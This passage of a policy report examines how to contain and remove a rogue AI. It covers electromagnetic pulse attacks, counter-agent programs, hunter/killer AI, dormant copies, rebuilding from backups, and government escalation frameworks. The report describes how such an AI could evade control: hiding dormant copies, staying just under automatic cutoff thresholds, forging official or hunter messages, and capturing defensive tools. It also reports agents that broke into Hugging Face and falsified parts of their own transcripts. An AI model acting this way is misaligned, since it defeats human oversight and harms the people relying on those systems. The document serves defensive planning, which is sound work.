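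The pulse has three parts. E1 is extremely fast and strong, and creates sudden high voltages in wires. E2 resembles the effects of lightning. E3 is slower and lasts longer, and disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which can drive damaging currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it is the most likely to destroy computers.

The usual planning figure for E1 is a peak of 50,000 volts per metre. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly raises that peak. A one-centimetre wire in that field picks up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage a small component, and longer wires pick up more.

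Buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field to a tenth, so the same one-centimetre wire picks up much less.

| Position of the wire | Field | Voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, at the peak | 50,000 volts per metre | 500 |
| Outdoors, at half the peak | 25,000 volts per metre | 250 |
| In the metal building, at the peak | 5,000 volts per metre | 50 |
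| In the metal building, at half the peak | 2,500 volts per metre | 25 |

Brick and concrete give less protection than metal, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against E1. The damage would depend on which way the cables ran, whether the machines were switched on, and many other factors. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

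The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can disable electrical equipment far away, but there is little historical evidence of how it would affect a modern data centre. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

Distance weakens the pulse as well. The bomb generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground. One burst at that height could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three quarters of the peak.

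Vermeer calculates that an attack on a tenth of the world's land would take 150 bursts. A tenth is about 15 million square kilometres, and each burst would cover 100,000. Covering just the mainland United States would take 50 to 100. The calculation assumes that the areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. If they were circles, they would have to overlap, and even the most efficient pattern would need about 21 per cent more bursts, or some 180. Fewer would be needed if a weaker field were enough, but nobody knows whether it would be.

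The bursts could not all happen at once. Each one disturbs the upper atmosphere, which has to settle before the next can work properly, and it is unclear how long that takes. The United States has enough warheads for 150 bursts, but the warheads would also need a suitable design, and missiles would have to deliver them to the right places at the right height.

A few bursts over known data centres would be easier to arrange, but authorities could also switch off those data centres on the ground, at least in countries that cooperate. A pulse would help most against copies scattered over millions of ordinary computers, which is also the case that needs the most bombs. The other nine tenths of the land would still have working computers.

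An electromagnetic pulse would probably harm people more than the AI. Large data centres are often in windowless buildings with metal or concrete walls, which protect the machines inside, while the power grid's very long wires are in the open. A pulse might therefore leave many of the AI's chips undamaged but destroy transformers that take years to replace. The AI would also lose mains electricity, which Vermeer notes might hinder it even if its computers survived. But it could run on generators for a while, competing with hospitals and waterworks for diesel. Restarting a grid is difficult even when its equipment is undamaged. Nuclear plants would also depend on backup generators to cool their fuel, and the pulse might have damaged the generators' controls.

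Vermeer assumes that an AI this dangerous could keep going without human maintainers. If it had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover faster than people, who would have lost the computers and telephones they needed to fight it. The attack would make sense only if its planners were confident that it would reduce the AI's threat to people more than it reduced people's ability to respond. That confidence seems hard to justify, because they could not test the weapon's effect and would know little about the AI's preparations.

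The attack might also start a nuclear war. To create a worldwide pulse, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons above other countries, wrecking their infrastructure. Russia or China would see the missiles launch, and Vermeer writes that the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear first strike. Even allies with nuclear weapons might respond. American leaders would have to convince other governments of their purpose beforehand, at a time when a rogue AI might be forging government messages.

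Vermeer considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. It may be a poor option even then, because an AI dangerous enough to justify the attack would probably have prepared to survive it.

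## Could obedient programs hunt down a hostile one, and how would anyone know it was gone?

A counter-agent is an obedient program that hunts a hostile one. In principle, it could delete a rogue AI from each machine and leave the machine working, whereas switching computers off or wrecking them with a nuclear pulse leaves nobody able to use them. People have used such programs against ordinary worms and botnets since the early 1970s, and some did more harm than good.

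### Reaper and Welchia

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved from one computer to another across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It only printed a message daring people to catch it. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper to find and delete the copies.

Reaper had an easy job hunting Creeper. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalls that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, whose operators had all agreed to take part. The machines already had software for receiving and starting visiting programs, so neither program had to break in. The one difficulty Tomlinson mentions is determining when Reaper had finished. With so few machines, it could keep a list and visit them all, unless part of the network became disconnected. Asked whether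 a modern Reaper could clean up today's malware, Tomlinson thought for "about 45 seconds" and doubted that it was practical.

An unknown programmer tried something similar in August 2003 without asking anyone. The Blaster worm had struck on 11 August through a flaw in Windows, and in its first few hours the number of infected machines doubled about every nine minutes. A week later a second worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw and one other. Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, describes what it did on each machine:

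1. It looked for Blaster's program file and deleted it.
2. It tried to download and install Microsoft's patch for the flaw.
3. It restarted the computer.
4. It sent short test messages, called pings, to other addresses to find more machines to enter.

The pings did much of the damage. Each ping is small, but if 50,000 machines each sent 100 a second (an assumed rate), their network would have to carry 5 million a second on top of its normal traffic. Welchia saturated a network that the US Navy shares with the Marine Corps and brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Blaster, the worm Welchia was supposed to remove, had not harmed that network because the antivirus software recognised it. The software did not yet recognise Welchia, and the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, which it had planned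 to install that week.

Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec told Naraine that Welchia was also keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reports that Welchia crashed a Windows service on some machines and left a file-transfer server on every machine it infected, which weakened their security. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

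Welchia's most useful feature was its expiry date, which made it delete itself when an infected computer restarted after 1 January 2004. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the infected machines, and that traffic returned to normal once the worm had removed itself from the rest. This is one network engineer's rough figure, but it suggests that the expiry date removed more copies of the worm than administrators did. Blaster outlived Welchia, and researchers still detected it coming from about 90,000 small blocks of internet addresses in August and September 2004.

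### Emotet and PlugX

Police have since removed malware from far more machines with much less trouble. Emotet was a botnet whose owners sold other criminals access to the infected computers. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, about 1.6 million computers worldwide were infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, over 45,000 of them in the United States. Police in several countries gained access to Emotet's servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. The infected computers already fetched updates from those servers, so they installed the police file without anyone having to break into them.

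The file first cut the computers off from the criminals. Then, on 25 April 2021, it triggered Emotet's removal from roughly a million machines, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, so a computer could still be infected after Emotet was gone.

TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, which found that the uninstaller was very simple and that one of its steps, moving a file, did not work. The failure seems to have been harmless, but a similar mistake in a program with more power over the computer could have done a lot of damage. Malwarebytes also said it was awkward for police to send code through a botnet.

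The removal of PlugX was smaller and more cautious. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used this malware since at least 2014, and their version spread on USB drives. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over a server that controlled it and found that the malware had a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it worked and changed nothing else on the computer. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

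Sekoia had also designed a more powerful method that would run new code on each machine and clean any USB drive plugged into it. The campaign mostly used the simpler command to reduce the risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

| Removal | Machines | Who agreed to it | How the code got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, early 1970s | At most 28 | Every operator | Software that accepted visiting programs | Deleted Creeper |
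| Welchia, 2003 | Unknown, but thousands in the US Navy alone | Nobody | Flaws in Windows | Overloaded networks; Blaster survived |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1 million | Authorities in several countries | Emotet's own update | Emotet gone; other malware stayed |
| PlugX in the US, 2024–25 | About 4,258 computers and networks | A federal court | PlugX's own delete command | PlugX gone, except from places the command could not reach |

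The police knew exactly which program they were removing, controlled the servers that gave it orders, and had legal authority. The FBI also tested its commands before sending them. Welchia's author had a known target too, but had no authority and no way to stop the worm when it started to clog networks.

Police could lose their two technical advantages against a rogue AI. Guan and colleagues' worm has no central server to take over. An AI that kept rewriting its own software would leave no fixed file to search for, and it would have no reason to keep a command that deleted it. Police could still get warrants and test their code, but they would have to find another way into each machine.

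### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer discusses two types of counter-agent that would find their own way into computers. The first, digital vermin, was proposed by a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less computing power. They would resemble the criminal programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

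Suppose a GPU divides its time equally among the programs running on it. If the AI shares the chip with nine vermin programs, it gets a tenth of the time, and a plan that took it an hour now takes ten hours. The owner's work slows down too. An AI with administrator rights could also close the vermin or give itself priority. Vermeer therefore suggests letting the vermin modify themselves to survive, but is unsure whether even then they could compete with a powerful AI.

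Ideally the vermin would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional, because the AI might find the switch and use it, and because recovery might matter less than stopping the AI by any means. Leaving it out seems unwise in all but the worst emergencies, because people could defeat the AI and then face millions of machines full of self-modifying programs that nobody could stop. Defenders who had enough control of a machine to run vermin on it could often shut it down instead. Vermin make the most sense when defenders can get into many machines but can't tell which ones the AI is using, since vermin don't need to recognise it.

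A hunter/killer AI would move from machine to machine, find the rogue AI and delete it. It would have to recognise its target, be good at breaking into computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and obey people throughout. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build a program that was both obedient and able to win. The rogue AI can act without permission and without avoiding damage to, say, a hospital's records. A hunter might lose if it had to observe those limits, but removing them might make it the next rogue AI. Gruetzemacher also expects that an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

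An obedient hunter program could be slow if a person had to approve each deletion. If the AI is on 100,000 machines and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals take about 3,300 hours, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts. The AI could move many times before the reviewers finished. Without approvals the hunter might finish in an hour, but a mistake in its code could reach every machine in that hour.

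Vermeer replies that the two sides would not have equal resources. A rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power one device at a time, against resistance, while defenders could give a hunter whole data centres. If an AI's abilities depend on computing power in practice, this advantage might make up for the hunter's constraints. It would probably help a great deal with finding flaws and analysing captured copies of the rogue AI. It would help less on an infected machine that had lost its connection, where the hunter would have to share a processor with its opponent and might have fewer access rights. The advantage would also shrink if the rogue AI had a data centre too, perhaps in a hostile country.

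Defenders could ease the dilemma by dividing the work. A capable AI would stay in an isolated data centre, study captured copies and write code to remove them. People would test that code, and a simple program without AI would carry it to the infected machines. Reviewers would approve each version of the code instead of each deletion, and the program sent to those machines could not make its own plans. Police used a similar approach against Emotet.

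The drawback is that testing takes time. If the rogue AI changed its software every hour and testing took a day, the removal code would always be out of date. The method would therefore work best after containment had slowed the AI down. Gruetzemacher would also use hunters mainly for neutralisation, because they cannot immediately cut off an AI's electricity, networks or chips.

A hunter that travels over the network can't reach new machines once a government has shut the network down. Vermeer suggests releasing the counter-agents before restricting the internet. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than a shutdown or a nuclear pulse, but calls them highly speculative. Neither type of counter-agent has got beyond a concept.

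### Friendly fire, capture and borders

A hunting program has to identify which machines contain the rogue AI, and even a low error rate does a lot of damage on the scale of the internet. Suppose it checks a billion computers, of which 100,000 are infected. It correctly flags 99 per cent of the infected ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the healthy ones. It would flag 99,000 infected computers and about a million healthy ones, so about ten in every eleven machines it acted against would be healthy.

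The problem is worse if the rogue AI uses a published model, because thousands of companies would have legitimately downloaded the same weights. A hunter that deleted every copy would destroy their software too. To find the rogue copies, it would have to determine what the software around each one was doing, which is much harder than comparing files.

Defensive software can do great damage even when customers chose to install it and it obeys its makers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted service at airlines and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. A hunting program that kept changing its methods to match a hostile one would get less testing than that update did.

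The rogue AI could also exploit the hunter. The hunter would carry working break-in tools onto machines that the AI controlled, where the AI could copy them. The AI could also mislead it by leaving a false log to make a machine look as if it had already been cleaned, or by forging a message from the hunter's operators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

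Operators could give each copy of the hunter only the tools it needed for its next few machines, and make it stop unless they renewed its permission every hour. These limits would reduce the damage from a copy that left its assigned machines or lost contact. They would help less if the hostile AI captured a copy, because an AI that controlled the machine might remove the permission check.

Other people's security software would also attack the hunter. Symantec wrote detection rules for Welchia just as it had for Blaster, because both were breaking into its customers' computers. If security companies agreed to let a particular hunter through, the rogue AI would have a good reason to imitate it. Two governments might also release hunters that mistook each other for the hostile program.

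National borders are another obstacle. Sekoia gave national authorities data on PlugX infections in their own countries and let each decide whether to remove them, which Security Affairs calls "sovereign disinfection". Infosecurity Magazine reports that 34 countries asked for the data. This was possible because a central server could send the delete command to chosen addresses. A hunter that copied itself from machine to machine would have trouble stopping at a border, since many companies' internal networks span several countries. A country that found the hunter in its computers might treat it as an attack. If the country kept it out, the rogue AI might have a refuge there.

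### AI that defends only where the owner agrees

AI can also find and repair flaws in software whose owners want the help. This doesn't require breaking into any computers, and it makes them safer against criminals as well as a rogue AI.

DARPA tested the idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final with automated systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws, triggered each flaw to show it was real, and wrote a patch. The systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, far less than a human specialist would charge for the same work.

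Since then, AI has begun to find flaws much faster than people can fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said at the time that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and write a repair that breaks nothing else, and for open-source programs that person is often a volunteer. If an AI reports 100 genuine flaws a week and the volunteers can repair 20, the backlog grows by more than 4,000 a year.

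A patch protects a system only after the owner installs it. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, explains why many owners don't. Some have forgotten that the machine exists, some bought it from a company that has since closed, and some have medical devices that regulations make difficult to update. CISA sometimes needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and owners leave most of the problems it detects unrepaired for the rest of the year. Newman wants well-meaning organisations to scan the whole internet for vulnerable machines, but he notes that nobody has that responsibility and that scanning other people's systems can lead to legal trouble.

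Like partial isolation, incomplete patching can help end an outbreak, because each infected machine then infects fewer others. Patching does nothing about an AI already on a machine, but it is the best use of defensive AI today, because it requires no new legal powers and the owner can test a patch before installing it.

### Copies that nobody finds

After defenders have run the hunting programs and patched their systems, somebody has to decide whether the rogue AI is gone. A dormant copy makes that very difficult. It is a file or small program that does nothing until it receives a signal, such as a date or a news report. While dormant, it uses no computing power and sends no messages, so software that looks for suspicious behaviour will miss it.

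Ordinary malware already survives where nobody can reach it remotely. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, the command to delete PlugX, which spreads through USB drives, could not clean an unplugged drive or a computer on an isolated network. An infected USB stick left in a drawer could start a new infection years later.

Even active malware can last for years if its victims don't notice it. In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool to remove Blaster and said it had helped clean 8 million computers, yet researchers monitoring the worm's traffic saw hardly any change.

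Defenders contained Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, but failed to neutralise it. It spread to millions of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and later also through USB drives and weak passwords. Each day the worm generated a list of 250 domain names where it might find new instructions, and a later version generated 50,000. Security companies and the organisations that manage domain names worked out the same lists and registered or blocked the names first.

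The worm's creators largely lost control of it and eventually abandoned it. But blocking their commands did not delete it from anyone's computer. Most owners did not know their computers were infected, and Conficker was harder to remove because it switched off Windows updates and blocked security companies' websites. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines still had it. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Conficker was one of the two viruses that staff found at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in 2016.

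Inspectors could instead check a random sample of computers. If a share *p* of all machines holds a copy, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If inspectors checked 30,000 computers and found nothing, they could therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one machine in 10,000 was infected. Among a billion computers, that still allows almost 100,000 copies. To be equally confident that fewer than ten remained, they would have to check about 260 million machines. These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a dormant copy.

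Nobody could therefore be sure that a rogue AI had gone from the whole internet. Defenders could still make any surviving copies much less dangerous by fixing the flaws the AI had used and changing the passwords it had stolen. A single company with a complete list of its machines, as Tomlinson had for Reaper, can do better by wiping and rebuilding every machine, including those where nothing was found.

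### Rebuilding from a trusted copy

The Danish shipping company Maersk had to do this in 2017. On 27 June a worm called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and scrambled the disks of computers around the world, causing more than $10 billion of damage. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but nobody could find one for its domain controllers, the machines that hold the list of users and control what each can log in to. Without those machines, the company could not rebuild the rest of its network.

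Maersk had about 150 domain controllers in different countries, which constantly copied their data to one another so that if one failed, the others could restore it. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at the same time. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. The link from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff did much of the ports' work by hand.

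The 150 machines protected Maersk against a broken disk, but they were a poor defence against something that could travel along the same links as the data. A backup kept disconnected from the network would have given the same protection as the power cut. Matsuoka advises organisations to keep at least one recovery copy off-line or under separate administration, and to keep ordinary AI agents from logging in to the backup system, since a hostile program may attack the backups first.

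NotPetya did its damage soon after it arrived, so Maersk could trust older data. Recovering from a rogue AI would be harder because it might hide before doing damage. If it had been in the network for 60 days, every backup from those 60 days might contain it. An organisation could reinstall its programs from the makers' original copies and take only its data from recent backups.

Data can be dangerous too if AI agents will read it. Many agents keep notes on their work and consult them later. Matsuoka warns that those notes can hold dormant instructions, which a newly installed agent would find and might follow. Staff should therefore rebuild an agent's memory from records whose origin they know, rather than restore the whole database without reading it.

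The order below follows Matsuoka's advice. The steps on choosing a backup and starting with the login servers reflect what happened at Maersk.

1. Cancel the passwords and permissions of every agent and automatic process, cut outside links, stop machines from synchronising with one another, and make shared storage read-only.
2. Save logs and copies of infected disks, so that investigators can work out when and how the AI got in.
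3. Choose a backup from before that date and check it on a computer with no network connection.
4. Rebuild the login servers on wiped or new machines, because everything else depends on them.
5. Reinstall programs, start-up settings and AI agents from trusted originals, then bring back the data.
6. Issue new passwords and keys, but only to machines that staff have rebuilt.
7. Test the rebuilt systems, including whether they try to contact anything they shouldn't.
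8. Reconnect them to the network last, a few at a time.

Doing the steps in the wrong order can undo the work. If staff issued new passwords before rebuilding the login servers, the AI could read those too. If they reconnected a clean machine while an infected one was still synchronising, the clean one could be reinfected within minutes.

Gruetzemacher proposes that AI data centres should have a "safe mode" for the testing stage, in which the machines start up but run only diagnostic programs until someone confirms that the threat is gone. Engineers would have to build this before an emergency. Even then, wiping a disk does not guarantee that the computer is clean, because malicious code can hide in firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine's components. Replacing the hardware would remove most of that risk, but few organisations could afford to replace everything, and after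 a global outbreak they would all be trying to buy new machines at once.

Reconnecting machines slowly gives staff a chance to notice a copy of the hostile program that they missed. If a company reconnected a tenth of its machines each week, it would finish in ten weeks, but a copy could stay dormant for longer than that. The company should therefore keep its trusted backup off-line after the restart, in case it has to rebuild everything again.

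## Who could order these measures, and when would they be worth the damage?

A company can decide to wipe its own machines and start again. But cutting a region's networks or a country's electricity affects millions of people who have no say in it, so somebody needs the authority to give the order and a way to judge whether the danger justifies the harm. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption would be justified to stop them.

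| Class | If the AI is working against people | If it is an accident | What the response disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; points where a person must approve | At most one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting networks; switching off groups of data centres | Emergency orders to AI companies; splitting up a national network | Networks, computing or robots across a region or country |
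| 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

OpenAI's halt of its September training run was a class 0 response because the company needed no outside help. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above that level. An AI that has reached two or three data centres has probably reached many more places, so any response beyond closing one building may have to be much larger.

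Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between the classes are vague. Counter-agents appear in class 0 in the main list but in class 1 in a footnote. Class 1 seems right for any program that would run on thousands of strangers' computers.

The best time to act may be short. Gruetzemacher describes a period just after a capable AI escapes, when it has not yet made backup copies and still depends on hardware that people can identify. Cutting off a few data centres might end the incident during that period but achieve very little a month later, so a government that spent the month arguing about who was in charge would act too late.

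### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically disconnect things quickly and let people reconnect them soon afterwards. Stock exchanges have used them since the crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day. The current American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large companies, with its level at the previous day's close.

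| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 5,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Trading pauses for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | Trading pauses for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading stops for the day |

(The two pauses apply only before 3.25 pm.)

A stock market circuit breaker pauses trading without anyone having to decide whether the fall is a panic, a software fault or a sensible reaction to bad news. The pause gives people time to find out, and then trading restarts. The 7 per cent breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13 per cent level on any of them.

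A badly set circuit breaker can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. On its fourth day of use, the index passed both levels within half an hour of opening, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the breaker closed the market. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

Breakers suit accidents because cutting the connection usually ends the trouble. If two companies' purchasing agents keep outbidding each other for electricity, disconnecting them stops the bidding, and neither will try to get round the disconnection. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should disconnect by default if somebody tampers with it, as OpenAI's Control Room does.

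An AI working against people could learn the threshold for an automatic cutoff and stay below it. If a carrier cut off any customer making 1,000 connection attempts a minute, the AI could make 999. It could also trigger the cutoff on purpose to cause a blackout. Against this type of AI, Gruetzemacher proposes escalation, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. People would move deliberately from isolating one system to disrupting networks and then to shutting down infrastructure. Each step would need approval from a higher level of government and would stay in force until someone had checked that the threat was gone.

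Breakers would meet little political resistance, and engineers could install many of them now. Only a national security system can provide the rules for escalation. Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility that infrastructure might have to shut down by default if nobody could reach the people in charge. Anyone able to cut the government's communications could then trigger a national shutdown, so a shutdown plan should keep a person in the decision chain, as the Soviet Perimeter system did.

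### Weighing a shutdown against a false alarm

The choice comes down to three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that the measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the measure itself causes. The measure is worth taking when

*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

*H* is usually smaller than the total damage the AI could do, because the measure may fail. If an AI would cause $160 billion of damage and a network cut had a one-in-four chance of preventing it, *H* would be $40 billion.

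The figures in this example are invented and include a money value for lives lost. Suppose cutting a region's networks for a day costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm if the threat is real. The cut is worth making if the chance of a real threat is above 5 per cent. A week-long national power shutdown that costs $600 billion and would prevent $2,000 billion of harm needs a chance above 30 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the government should cut the region's networks and leave the power on.

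An alarm is often much weaker evidence of a real incident than it seems. Suppose a real incident occurs in one month in 1,000, and the alarm goes off in 90 per cent of months with an incident and 1 per cent of months without one. In 100,000 months there would be 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm was correct would be only 8.3 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance that the threat is real | Regional network cut (costs $2 billion) | National power shutdown (costs $600 billion) |
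|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, false in 5% of quiet months | 1.8% | Prevents $0.7 billion on average: wait | Prevents $35 billion: wait |
| One alarm, false in 1% of quiet months | 8.3% | Prevents $3.3 billion: act | Prevents $165 billion: wait |
| Two independent alarms, each false in 1% | 89% | Prevents $36 billion: act | Prevents $1,780 billion: act |

A second check changes the answer completely, but only if it is independent. Two monitors that run the same AI model may make the same mistake or miss the same forgery. The check also takes time, during which the AI may be spreading. In this example, a power shutdown is worth its cost only if it can still prevent at least about $674 billion in harm, so waiting for the check is a mistake if the delay would reduce the preventable harm below that.

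Under Gruetzemacher's rougher rule, a class of measures becomes justified when the incident does about as much damage as the measures would. That agrees with the formula if the threat is certain and the measure works. If there is only a one in two chance that the threat is real, the formula requires the preventable harm to be twice the damage the measures would do.

When human survival is at stake, the formula can justify drastic measures on very weak evidence. If *H* were $1,000 trillion, a 0.06 per cent chance of a real threat would justify a national blackout. Even the worst alarm in the table, which is wrong 98 times in 100, would be good enough. People are bad at estimating such small probabilities, and a hostile state could fake an alarm to make a country switch off its own power. Gruetzemacher therefore asks for extremely high confidence before any class 2 measure, while conceding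 that nobody may be able to get it quickly. That seems the right default, though it means accepting some risk of acting too late.

### RAND's exercise

RAND has used a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how people might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 players acted as the senior officials who advise an American president in a crisis.

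In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

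What the players wanted to do in the first half depended mainly on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks |

These responses are incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help search the world's networks. Choosing wrongly could be disastrous either way. The players therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the formula, *C* is low enough for these measures that *p* hardly matters.

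The players found that they lacked most of what they needed. They wanted to shut down particular systems, but had no list of what to unplug first and doubted that the government could carry out such a shutdown at all. They also wanted:

- a team that could capture and analyse a copy of the AI within days, probably with help from AI companies;
- communications that the AI could not have compromised;
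- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- a way to counterattack, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons;
- a private channel to the Chinese government about rogue AI.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which could supply the last of these if it works. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

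Four runs are a small sample, and roughly two thirds of the players were analysts with no government role listed. The exercise recorded what players wanted to do but could not test whether any of it would work. It also made identifying the culprit easier than it may be in a real incident, because the players eventually learned for certain who was responsible. OpenAI had the logs and still took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. An outside government investigating an AI that was trying to frame someone else might need much longer.

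### The plans that exist

Governments have plans for large cyberattacks and other emergencies, but few of these plans specify when to shut something down. Peter Huang was a little too harsh when he concluded, after taking part in a different exercise, that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the situations it covered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes that exercise.

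*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and found that developers and governments did not agree on the warning signs. The RAND team recommended that developers write rules for raising an alarm and practise using them, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. OpenAI has since adopted its 30-minute rule for stopping suspicious activity, but the rule applies only to its own staff and does not establish when a government should act.

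The American plan for responding to cyberattacks dates from 2016, when Barack Obama's administration introduced a scale with six colour-coded levels. According to the Associated Press article *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016), level 3, orange, triggers a high-level federal response. Level 5, black, means an "imminent threat" to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

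CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) assigns each agency a role. CISA would help victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and the FBI would pursue the attackers, and the Director of National Intelligence's office would coordinate intelligence. For a serious incident, the agencies would form a joint group to plan the response. But the draft is explicitly not a step-by-step manual, and it is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. It covers only the computer side of an incident and leaves physical effects, such as flooded streets or hospitals without power, to other plans. The government normally stays out of a private company's own response to an attack. A black-level attack would therefore bring the agencies together without giving any of them a new power to disconnect a network. The public comment period ended in February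 2025, and in late November 2026 the Greek news site ot.gr was still describing the update as a draft.

China has a more unified system. Its emergency law divides the management of every crisis into four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rebuilding. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose adding a tool that Western developers already use. A company would announce in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results would require action, and what it would do. If a model proved able to copy itself to other computers, for example, the company might have to move it to a more secure building before training it further.

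The proposal is sensible because it uses institutions that already handle floods and epidemics, but it mainly serves the first two phases. The team compares it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 cover the response phase, with four levels of severity, but Zhang and colleagues note that existing rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security.

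Zhang and colleagues also compare how quickly developers elsewhere must report incidents. The EU's voluntary code gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several groups of machines in about half a day, so a government that relied on these reports could easily hear about an escape after the best moment to contain it.

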